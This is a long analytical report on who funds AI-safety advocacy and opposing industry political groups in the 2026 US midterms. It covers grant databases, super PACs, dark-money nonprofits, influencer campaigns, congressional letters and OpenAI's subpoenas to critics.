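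None of this shows whether a grantee's claims are true. METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. Whether that is correct doesn't depend on who paid for the research, and other researchers can check it. Knowing who paid is a good reason to check more carefully, especially when the work relies on confidential access.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, is a useful test case because its financial link to Anthropic is closer than METR's. Its main funder is Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first. That could reflect favouritism, or Anthropic could simply be better than its competitors at what SaferAI measures. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of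 1.7 out of 5, so Tallinn's investment in Anthropic didn't stop the group from publishing bad news about the company. Because SaferAI publishes its method, a sceptic could score the same companies independently and check whether Anthropic still comes first.

### What would show control

A grant agreement would be good evidence of control if it let the funder approve publications, choose staff or forbid criticism of particular companies. The database does not include these agreements, and Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest policy does not discuss grant conditions, so a reporter would probably have to get a copy from a grantee. An agreement that guaranteed the grantee's freedom to publish would be evidence against control, and the funder or the grantee could release one.

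Altered findings would be even stronger evidence of control. A reporter would need a draft, the funder's comments on it and a published version whose conclusion had changed without a good scientific reason. Comments alone would not be enough, since researchers often ask funders and other experts to review drafts. This evidence would most likely come from former employees.

Withdrawn grants could also be evidence of control if a funder dropped a group after an unwelcome finding but kept funding similar groups that were more agreeable. Nobody has connected Redwood's lost revenue in 2024 to an unwelcome finding, though it might look like an example to someone who saw only that year's tax return. Redwood received its largest known grant from the same funder the next year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is highly critical of these arrangements, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic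 had directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

Neither Politico's investigation nor Bass's post contains evidence of these kinds. This counts in the funder's favour, but less than it would in a field with many large donors. Someone Coefficient Giving had pressured would have good reason to keep quiet about it if they still wanted to work on AI safety.

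## Political spending on AI that is harder to trace

Testing whether a donor controls a group requires knowing who the donor is. For Open Philanthropy's grantees, finding out usually takes a few minutes. How easily the companies and investors who want lighter AI rules can be identified depends on the legal form they used, and the same is true of some campaigners for stricter rules. The biggest election group on the industry's side names its donors, but its sister nonprofit doesn't have to, and neither does the nonprofit behind the main election group on the AI safety side.

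### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 and supports candidates through two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. According to Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political money, the network copies the design of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted stricter rules, and helped friendly candidates in both parties.

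Super PACs must name their donors, so reporters could identify them without a leak. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. These gifts total $75 million, and the network's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million by July 2026, so three households probably supplied most of the money. The network also received an unusual $100,000 donation from Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Perplex AI is technically separate from Perplexity, an AI search company that is a government contractor, and the law bars contractors from spending on federal elections.

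The network's claims about its size are harder to match to its filings. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) points out that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. By July 2026, the three super PACs were still about $49 million short of the $125 million. Some of the difference could be money for the sister nonprofit, and some is probably unpaid pledges. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million gift after OpenAI's employees objected. If the network had counted that pledge, it would explain about half of the $49 million gap.

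It is also hard to see whom the network paid. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, filed a complaint with the FEC. According to the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its money, over $6.4 million, to a new company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

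The watchdog argues that two brand-new companies could not have supplied everything the super PACs reported buying, and must have passed the money to established firms, which the law requires the super PACs to name. The two companies had received a combined $38.7 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the news site The Intercept. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint, so the allegation remains untested.

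Voters can at least find out who paid for an advertisement if they look. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study for the investigative group Bellingcat, covers more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement, from Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A viewer of either would have had little reason to suspect that the sponsor cared about AI.

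Public filings still let reporters analyse how AI super PACs spend their money, which nobody can do in the same way for a group that doesn't report its spending race by race. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used FEC records and independent race ratings to calculate that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported, many of them in safe seats. The group also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation.

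### OpenAI and its president's money

The FEC record lists Brockman, not his employer, as a donor. OpenAI says that he and his wife gave in a personal capacity, and that the company has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or its nonprofit and has funded neither.

Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, has collected evidence of a closer connection between OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies, and WIRED reported that he helped set up the super PAC. He told WIRED he was no longer involved in its daily decisions. An AI policy strategist in Washington said congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. In a June 2026 text message to a Transformer reporter, Nathan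 Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder, which OpenAI denied.

The FEC filings support OpenAI's denial for the super PACs, but they can't show whether the company gave money to the nonprofit. Leamer was in a position to know, but he could have been using the company's name to mean its president. Lehane's help is well documented, though no disclosure form requires that kind of support to be reported. A critic of Open Philanthropy would call a similar connection a network, and it seems fair to use the same word here, with the same caution about who controls whom.

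### Build American AI and the influencers

Build American AI is Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. It incorporated in Nevada in July 2025 as a 501(c)(4) social welfare group and launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Leading the Future provides some of its money. According to Transformer, Build American AI almost certainly has other donors, whose names it never has to make public.

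In spring 2026 the group paid lifestyle influencers to promote American AI on social media. The first posts, including one from a Virginia mother with 412,000 Instagram followers, were about innovation and jobs. In the next stage, SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, was offering $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Build American AI supplied sample lines, including one in which the speaker has "just learned" that China might take her children's personal data. The group had begun with creators whose audiences were left-leaning and interested in family life, and it wanted to expand to political commentators and male lifestyle influencers.

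The campaign came to light because SM4 offered the work to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specialises in influencers. She confirmed the details with other creators who had received similar offers and published the story in WIRED in May. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces long passages from her story. Two of the influencers had labelled their posts as advertisements without naming the advertiser. A post of 1 April by a third, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers, also didn't name the advertiser when WIRED saw it. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that the post had since been edited to name Build American AI as a partner.

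Public records would have been little help. The group's tax return for 2026 could appear as late as November 2027, a year after the midterms, and it has to list only the group's five highest-paid outside contractors. That list might include SM4 but not the influencers SM4 hired.

Other investigations have depended on similar luck. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry, looked into a news site called The Wire by Acutus that had no named editors or owner. According to *The Influence Machine*, a blog essay on the industry's political money, the site had published 94 articles since late December 2025, and detection software judged 69 percent of them entirely machine-written. Such software makes mistakes, but the site's code was better evidence because it contained a "Generate Story Draft" button and an AI interviewer that emailed people under invented names. One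 recipient was Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Johnston traced the site to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network.

Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge, and that it had dropped the vendor. This may be true, but it is hard for outsiders to check because the network's filings name two Delaware companies instead of most of the firms that did the work.

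The evidence about some anonymous accounts on X is weaker. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the network to "Doomers are dumb", an account that mocks people worried about AI. It appeared ten days after Build American AI incorporated. It switched to posting about AI around the time the group began campaigning publicly. "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed opponent it argued with, made the same switch that day. The shared date suggests one person may have run both accounts, but dates alone don't show who paid that person.

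In November 2026 Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, reported a larger campaign. Its article *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles that favoured the industry. Some defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI. Others were connected to Innovation Council Action, a social welfare group that promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI and doesn't disclose its donors. The campaigns helped Nvidia, but that isn't evidence that Nvidia paid for them.

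In each case, investigators started from a mistake by the campaign, such as an offer to the wrong journalist, exposed code or a single accurate label. Other campaigns have probably gone undetected because nobody made such a mistake.

### Trade associations and company-funded groups

Trade associations are older than influencer campaigns and matter at least as much to legislation. TechNet and NetChoice both lobby on AI. TechNet opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and NetChoice campaigns against state AI laws. Both list their members, including Google and Meta, on their websites. Their lobbying reports give quarterly totals.

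The public knows who belongs to these associations and roughly how much the associations spend on lobbying, but not how much each member pays or which members asked for a particular position. A company can therefore easily support regulation in its own name while its association works against the bill, and then say, perhaps truthfully, that it disagreed with the association.

A company-funded advocacy group can be harder to recognise because its name may not suggest an industry. The American Edge Project presented itself as a coalition defending American innovation. In May 2020, about five months after it formed, the Washington Post reported that Facebook was helping to set it up. The group's first tax return, which covered the period to October 2020, showed a single contribution of $4 million, which reporters traced to Facebook. The group has since campaigned on AI, warning that the wrong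 American rules would help China.

The group did not have to name Facebook in its return, which could have arrived as late as September 2021, about 21 months after the group formed. Journalists named Facebook much sooner. The return would have been far less useful to journalists if five companies had each given $800,000.

Direct lobbying is the most visible part of the industry's spending. *The Influence Machine* puts federal lobbying by technology companies with major AI operations at over $100 million in 2025. That figure covers all the issues these companies lobby on, including tax and privacy, so it can't be compared directly with grants for AI safety.

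### Charitable giving as political influence

Companies also give to charities, and economists have tested whether they do so partly for political reasons. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues used the grant lists that the foundations of large American corporations must publish. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district, although the committee assignment should not have changed those charities' needs. Donations from the company's political action committee, which are openly political, followed the same pattern. When a member left Congress, charitable giving to the district fell for a time.

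They estimated from these patterns that about 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That amount was about two and a half times what companies gave through their political action committees, and about 35 percent of spending on federal lobbying. The estimate comes from a simple model of political influence, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

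A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), is closer to the argument about think tanks. Bertrand and colleagues compared corporate foundations' grants with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2015. Soon after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' were. When grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

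These results don't show that companies dictated the comments. A company could choose nonprofits that already planned to say the same thing, and its grant could pay for the staff time to say it. The effect on an official reading the comments is similar either way, because some of the support that looks independent comes from groups the company funds.

Neither study was about AI, but the second describes nearly what critics accuse Open Philanthropy of. A researcher could apply the same method to Open Philanthropy's grantees, since the grant dates and many of the comments are public. Applying it to Build American AI's donors or TechNet's members would be much harder. A company that gives to charities directly rather than through a foundation also leaves no list of grants.

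### Public First Action

The AI safety side also has untraceable money. Public First Action, a social welfare group that favours stronger safeguards for AI, set out to counter Leading the Future. It copied part of that group's structure, with one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a third called Public First.

The best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave the nonprofit $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Anthropic and the nonprofit could legally have kept the gift private, but Anthropic announced it. Transformer found six individual donors to the super PACs in the first months of 2026, including two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave the most, at $500,000. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO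 donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had since given $1 million.

The super PACs had also received at least $5.5 million from Public First Action. Transformer reasoned that the condition on Anthropic's gift ruled it out as the source, so the money must have come from undisclosed donors. This is sound if Public First Action kept its promise to Anthropic. But if Anthropic's money pays for staff, research and issue advertising, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

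The amount is likely much larger now, because Transformer wrote before the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's main AI safety law. By July the three super PACs had spent $20.8 million on elections, according to Citation Needed, but their filings showed only $9.2 million raised. Some of the gap existed because donor reports come later than advertising reports. The later filings may list only the nonprofit as the source of much of that money.

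Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. (The article wrongly calls the nonprofit a super PAC.) Anthropic's half would be $40 million, which fits a July Reuters report of another $20 million gift. That leaves up to $40 million from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify.

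Public First Action, whose website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. The group argues that AI companies should disclose information so that outsiders can check what powerful organisations say about themselves. That reasoning also applies to a group spending millions on elections, even if the public may reasonably have a stronger claim to know about dangerous technology than about a donor's political gifts. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". This is accurate, and Leading the Future could say the same about Build American AI.

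The industry's network, Leading the Future, has been more open about its election money than Public First's. When Transformer compared them, Leading the Future's super PACs took their money from named donors, while Public First's took millions from a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors. Leading the Future has been less open about its vendors, and nothing comparable to the influencer campaign or the Acutus site has come to light on the other side. A watchdog also complained that DREAM NYC, a smaller super PAC that supported Bores, was close enough to his campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

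Many of the AI safety groups funded by Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, would like Public First to succeed. The article is therefore better evidence of Transformer's independence than the publication's mild remarks about Coefficient Giving are.

### Humans First

Humans First describes itself as a nonpartisan movement that gives ordinary people a say in AI policy. It holds town hall meetings and supports state bills. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a fake grassroots campaign built by effective altruists to win over conservatives.

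As its main evidence, the article reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, and incorporated a companion lobbying organisation two months later. It also says that Coefficient Giving has given the Center more than $12 million, that Humans First's early Instagram account featured mostly staff of effective altruist organisations, and that the group's website doesn't mention its founders. Incorporation papers are public, so readers can check who set up the group.

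If these details are right, Humans First should have told people who started it. Most supporters of a movement for "everyday people" would not expect it to have been founded by two employees of a national AI safety organisation. The article does not show that the Center for AI Safety or Coefficient Giving paid for any of it. The two men could have acted on their own time with other people's money, although their employer likely at least knew, since it was small and both founders worked there.

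The Center's tax return should show any sizeable grant to Humans First. But the 2026 return may not appear until late 2027, and it would not clearly show any staff time the Center contributed.

The rest of the article is less careful. It calls the group a "censorship vehicle" but quotes no proposal from Humans First to restrict speech. It suggests that the organisers "harvested" the scepticism of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative broadcasters who signed a declaration on AI in early 2026, though it accepts that their views might be genuine. Public worry about AI was real. In the NBC exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The poll doesn't prove that Humans First has many real members. The group could show that by publishing the number of its small donors or local chapters.

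### Who pays the critics

Much less is known about who funds the attacks on AI safety groups than about who funds the groups. According to Pixel Envy, the Bull Moose Project, which published the $43 billion total, shares an address with the Conservative Partnership Institute and has financial ties to it. President Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. These ties connect the Bull Moose Project to a political network, much as its own report connects AI safety groups to one. They don't show who paid for the report, and Pixel Envy offers no evidence of a payment from an AI company.

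The New York Post's article on that report quoted Leamer, of Build American AI, accusing "doomers" of disregarding the consequences of their campaign. The article said who funded the people he was criticising, but didn't mention that the super PAC behind his group gets its money from AI investors and OpenAI's president.

The same question applies to the groups that investigate the industry. The Campaign Legal Center, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project are nonprofits that generally don't have to name their donors. Readers can check their findings about Delaware companies and website code without knowing who the donors are, just as they can check the arithmetic in the Bull Moose report.

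Donors on both sides now have more reason to avoid attention. In a poll of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate helped by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect. But Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, publicly distanced himself from the network in October. Donors who leave super PACs for this reason could easily give to groups that don't have to disclose their donors.

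### What the 2026 totals cover

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from $79 million to over $180 million, mainly because they cover different things. Tech Influence Watch, the tracker that Stan cites, found $79 million of super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports the broadcaster CNBC's figures for each camp, compiled from FEC filings up to 20 October. Leading the Future had spent about $34 million, and groups favouring safeguards about $39 million. Together they had spent about $73 million, although CNBC's total is $78.5 million.

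Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and about $10 million on the general election, for a total of roughly $37 million through election day.

NDTV Profit reports much higher figures, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and over $63 million for Public First. The Public First figure comes from the group itself and is at least $24 million more than all the pro-safeguard groups had reported spending on federal candidates by 20 October. Part of the difference is late spending, spending on state races, and transfers such as the $3 million Public First sent to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047. Much of the rest may be advertising about issues rather than candidates, which nonprofits don't have to itemise for the FEC.

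The largest total comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which reports that AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. This figure counts gifts rather than spending and includes Anthropic's money as well as Leading the Future's, so it does not measure the amount spent against regulation. The super PACs must report their donors from the final weeks before the vote by 3 December.

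| Group | Can the public name the donors? | Can it see where the money went? | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | Yes | Races and sums, but mostly not the final vendors, if the complaint is right | About $37 million on federal races; at least $54 million in all |
| Build American AI | No, apart from Leading the Future | Very little before its tax return | One $10 million campaign |
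| Public First's super PACs | Partly, since their own nonprofit is a major donor | Races and sums | Most of the $39 million that pro-safeguard groups spent on federal races by 20 October |
| Public First Action | Anthropic only | Transfers to super PACs, but little else before its tax return | $80 million raised, about half from Anthropic |
| Guardrails Alliance | Yes | Races and sums | More than $1.3 million |
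| Innovation Council Action | No | Very little | Not known |
| TechNet and NetChoice | Members, but not what each pays | Lobbying totals | Quarterly lobbying totals only |
| American Edge Project | Facebook, through journalists | Larger grants and total spending | $4 million in its first tax year |
| Humans First | No | Not yet | Not known |
| Bull Moose Project | No | Very little | Not known |
| Open Philanthropy | Usually Good Ventures | Most grants, within months | Over $1 billion directed in 2025, for all causes |

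## What exposure has cost grantees, and how they and their funders responded

A hostile article can embarrass a group without changing what it can do. Some people have gone further, writing to government agencies or serving legal demands because of what they knew or suspected about AI safety groups' funding. One senator cited Open Philanthropy's grant pages in a letter to a grantee, but there is little sign that any grantee lost a contract or a post because of such letters. The best-documented harm came from OpenAI and had nothing to do with the grants database.

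### Letters from Congress

The closest case to a lost partnership involves RAND. In late 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government science agency, was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to give research grants to two outside groups. In a letter on 14 December, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, its senior Democrat and four other members criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for the grants. The letter named neither group, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that RAND was one of them and that its ties to Open Philanthropy worried the committee. NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

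Open Philanthropy had given RAND over $15 million that year. Politico probably got this figure from the funder's website, because Good Ventures did not sign its 2022–23 tax return until the following May. But the letter's stated complaint would have been fair whoever funded RAND, since groups normally compete for public research money. The letter also cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not been peer reviewed. If RAND did lose a grant, which the article doesn't establish, its funder was at most one of several reasons.

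Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the database when he questioned RAND about its help in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risks, citing a Politico article and two of Open Philanthropy's grant pages (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He gave RAND two weeks to name everyone who had worked on the order, and anyone whom another organisation had paid for their work at RAND since January 2021.

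In the letter, Cruz also calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. It belonged to neither company, and reading the grant pages evidently didn't prevent the mistake. Cruz would probably have written to RAND without those pages, since most of the letter concerns the executive order and RAND's research on disinformation. As a member of the minority party, he could not force RAND to reply. The only burden on RAND that the letter itself shows is the work of answering it, if RAND did answer.

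Two months earlier, Cruz had asked four federal agencies about staff paid by outsiders. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a nonprofit or university can lend an employee to an agency and keep paying them. His letter to the National Science Foundation, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), says that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" in AI roles at the National Security Council and two government departments. Cruz cites the New York Post for this and Politico's story on the Horizon fellows for critics' concerns, but he does not cite the grants database. He also objects to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, paying for staff in the White House science office.

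Horizon's fellows do not seem to have lost their posts. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that Horizon had placed every fellow so far and that all who finished had stayed in policy or public service. But the evaluation may predate the criticism, so it is weak evidence.

In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, had registered as a foreign agent. US law requires this of some foreign organisations that take part in American politics. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* lists his grounds as a planned conference in San Francisco, comments on US policy, testimony and lobbying. Cruz's letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, cites GovAI's own annual report. GovAI said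 it would cooperate with the authorities if required.

After becoming the committee's chairman, Cruz opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had supported Biden's order. This time he asked about federal grants, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. These groups had different funders, but all had worked on AI policies that Cruz opposed. He seems to have chosen them because of those policies and then looked for funding to investigate.

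Refused meetings would leave less evidence than letters, because an office that ignores a request rarely explains why. At least in autumn 2026, some advocates found access easier. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a magazine interview with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligent AI. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but at one meeting planned with a single representative, about six members came by with questions.

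Soares has an interest in sounding popular, and the breach of Hugging Face had just alarmed many lawmakers. A group could still lose meetings because of its funder when lawmakers are less alarmed, or when officials already dislike its aims. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, and that the Trump administration treated AI safety as something to push back against.

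### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit business, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, was suing it. During that case OpenAI served subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence) on several small nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy brought one to his home. By Calvin's account, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and its communications with Musk, and demanded all of Calvin's private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode had worked on.

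On 19 August a man delivered a subpoena to Tyler Johnston's home. Johnston was the only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Field 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). He said the subpoena was nearly identical to Encode's. It demanded his communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

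OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He called the subpoenas routine, said companies normally use sheriffs to deliver them, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

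The question about Musk was reasonable. A competitor who is suing a company might well pay its critics, and OpenAI could not have checked this in the groups' public tax returns. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Johnston said the same of the Midas Project and added that he would have told OpenAI so if it had simply asked.

The demands for messages about SB 53 are much harder to justify. A request limited to Musk would have covered any that mentioned him. Calvin made the same distinction, saying that one could perhaps have believed OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and Musk.

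Calvin called this "the most stressful period of my professional life", according to *The Influence Machine*. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston says insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena. This is only his account, but an insurer's rejection letter could confirm it. The subpoenas also worried people at nonprofits that had not received one, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

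Neither group stopped work. SB 53 became law that September, and the Midas Project went on to investigate the industry's publicity campaigns.

OpenAI was looking for Musk's money, so Open Philanthropy's database could not have led it to these groups. If anything, the lack of a public record made the suspicion easier to raise. If each group had listed all its donors on its website, the demand might have looked less reasonable, but a lawyer who suspected secret funding would probably have wanted more proof.

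### How grantees and funders have responded

Some groups have broadened their funding. METR has a wide range of supporters, and Coefficient Giving now raises money from donors other than Good Ventures. Criticism may be one reason, but Good Ventures also withdrew from some areas in 2024, which forced the affected groups to find other funders regardless of what critics wrote. Few groups could do without Moskovitz's money as easily as the Future of Life Institute, which has its own endowment.

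Changing funders doesn't end the criticism if the new funder also publishes its grants. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X that warned about AI, and staff at several AI safety groups shared it within minutes. In *Follow the Power*, amuseonx used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list to connect these groups to Jaan Tallinn and, through him, to Anthropic. The list showed $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025.

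The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. It also cites a grant to the AI Policy Institute, although the person who shared the thread worked for the AI Policy Network. The two organizations may be connected, but a grant to one does not necessarily fund the other. The article makes the same argument about Tallinn that critics make about Open Philanthropy, which is funded by a different billionaire.

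Clear examples of groups refusing Coefficient Giving's money are hard to find. METR doesn't name it as a supporter, but that could mean METR declined an offer, never asked, or asked and didn't get a grant. METR's published refusal of money from AI companies helped when Kevin Bass attacked it, because reporters could compare his accusation with the policy. The Tarbell Center has also disclosed its main funder and published its position on donor influence. Such policies are easy to adopt, and outsiders can hold a group to them later.

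Other groups and funders have said little. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about its partnership with NIST. Coefficient Giving declined to comment for the Inquirer's article on AI safety influencers, and Tallinn did not respond. The article reported that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, were early investors in Anthropic, but it included no explanation from either side.

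Moskovitz and Berger replied about the Anthropic shares after Bass called for a congressional investigation, and Protos printed their answers alongside his claims. But a commenter responded to Berger by changing the subject to Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. Readers may find a correction useful even when the critic does not accept it.

Some people in the field want to publish much more. Matt Brooks, who runs a software company, is building a public database of AI safety groups and projects that need money. He and his colleagues will fill in the first profiles from public sources, and groups can then add how long their money will last and which other funders they have applied to. They also plan to give out $1 million with Manifund, a funding platform, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and promise to publish every application, review and decision.

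The database is for new donors who lack contacts in the field. If it works as planned, it will also give critics information that Open Philanthropy's database never did, including how badly a group needs its next grant and what reviewers thought of the group. Established groups could probably withstand that, but a lone researcher who applies for $10,000 may be less comfortable with a public rejection. The donor paying for most of the project stayed anonymous in its announcement.

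### Options for changing what the public can see

Publishing less about each grant is the easiest option, and Coefficient Giving moved that way in 2025 by ending most of its summaries. This would have done little to prevent the cases above, because Cruz and amuseonx mainly needed a recipient and an amount. It also leaves readers to guess what the money was for. A funder could remove recipients' names too, but concealing who it funds also attracts accusations.

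In September 2026 two House Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service to investigate groups that oppose data centres, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). They allege that a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai, sent $278 million to American advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous donor-advised fund. The groups are not AI safety grantees, and the central allegation is foreign influence, but the chairmen treated the secrecy of the funding as a further reason to investigate.

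Delaying publication would protect grantees while legislators debate a bill, but it would make the database less useful to other donors and to people seeking grants. It works only if the grants don't appear in another public record first. Cruz's staff last visited the RAND grant pages on 21 June 2024. Five weeks earlier, Good Ventures had signed a tax return that listed more money for RAND than Cruz's letter did. If Open Philanthropy had held back its pages, a determined investigator could soon have found the larger figure in that return.

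Having more funders would help grantees even if publicity were not a concern, since a group with five donors can survive losing one. It would also weaken the claim that AI safety groups are one billionaire's network. But grantees would have to write more applications and reports, the new donors may own shares in AI companies, and the public would have less information if those donors used donor-advised funds.

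None of these options affects the industry groups that keep their donors private. Only a law could make both sides disclose their donors. Democrats in Congress have repeatedly introduced the DISCLOSE Act since 2010, but it has never become law. Recent versions would make groups that spend on federal elections name donors of $10,000 or more, including when the money passes through another organisation. That would probably reveal who gave Public First Action the millions it passed to its super PACs. It would not cover most grants to think tanks, or Build American AI's influencer videos about China if they mentioned no candidate.

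A law requiring every charity to publish its donors would cover more, but courts might overturn it. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to report their large donors to the state, because it burdened freedom of association. California had meant to keep those names confidential, so a law requiring publication would be harder to defend. Small donors to unpopular causes have good reason to value this protection, and a high reporting threshold would keep most of their names private.

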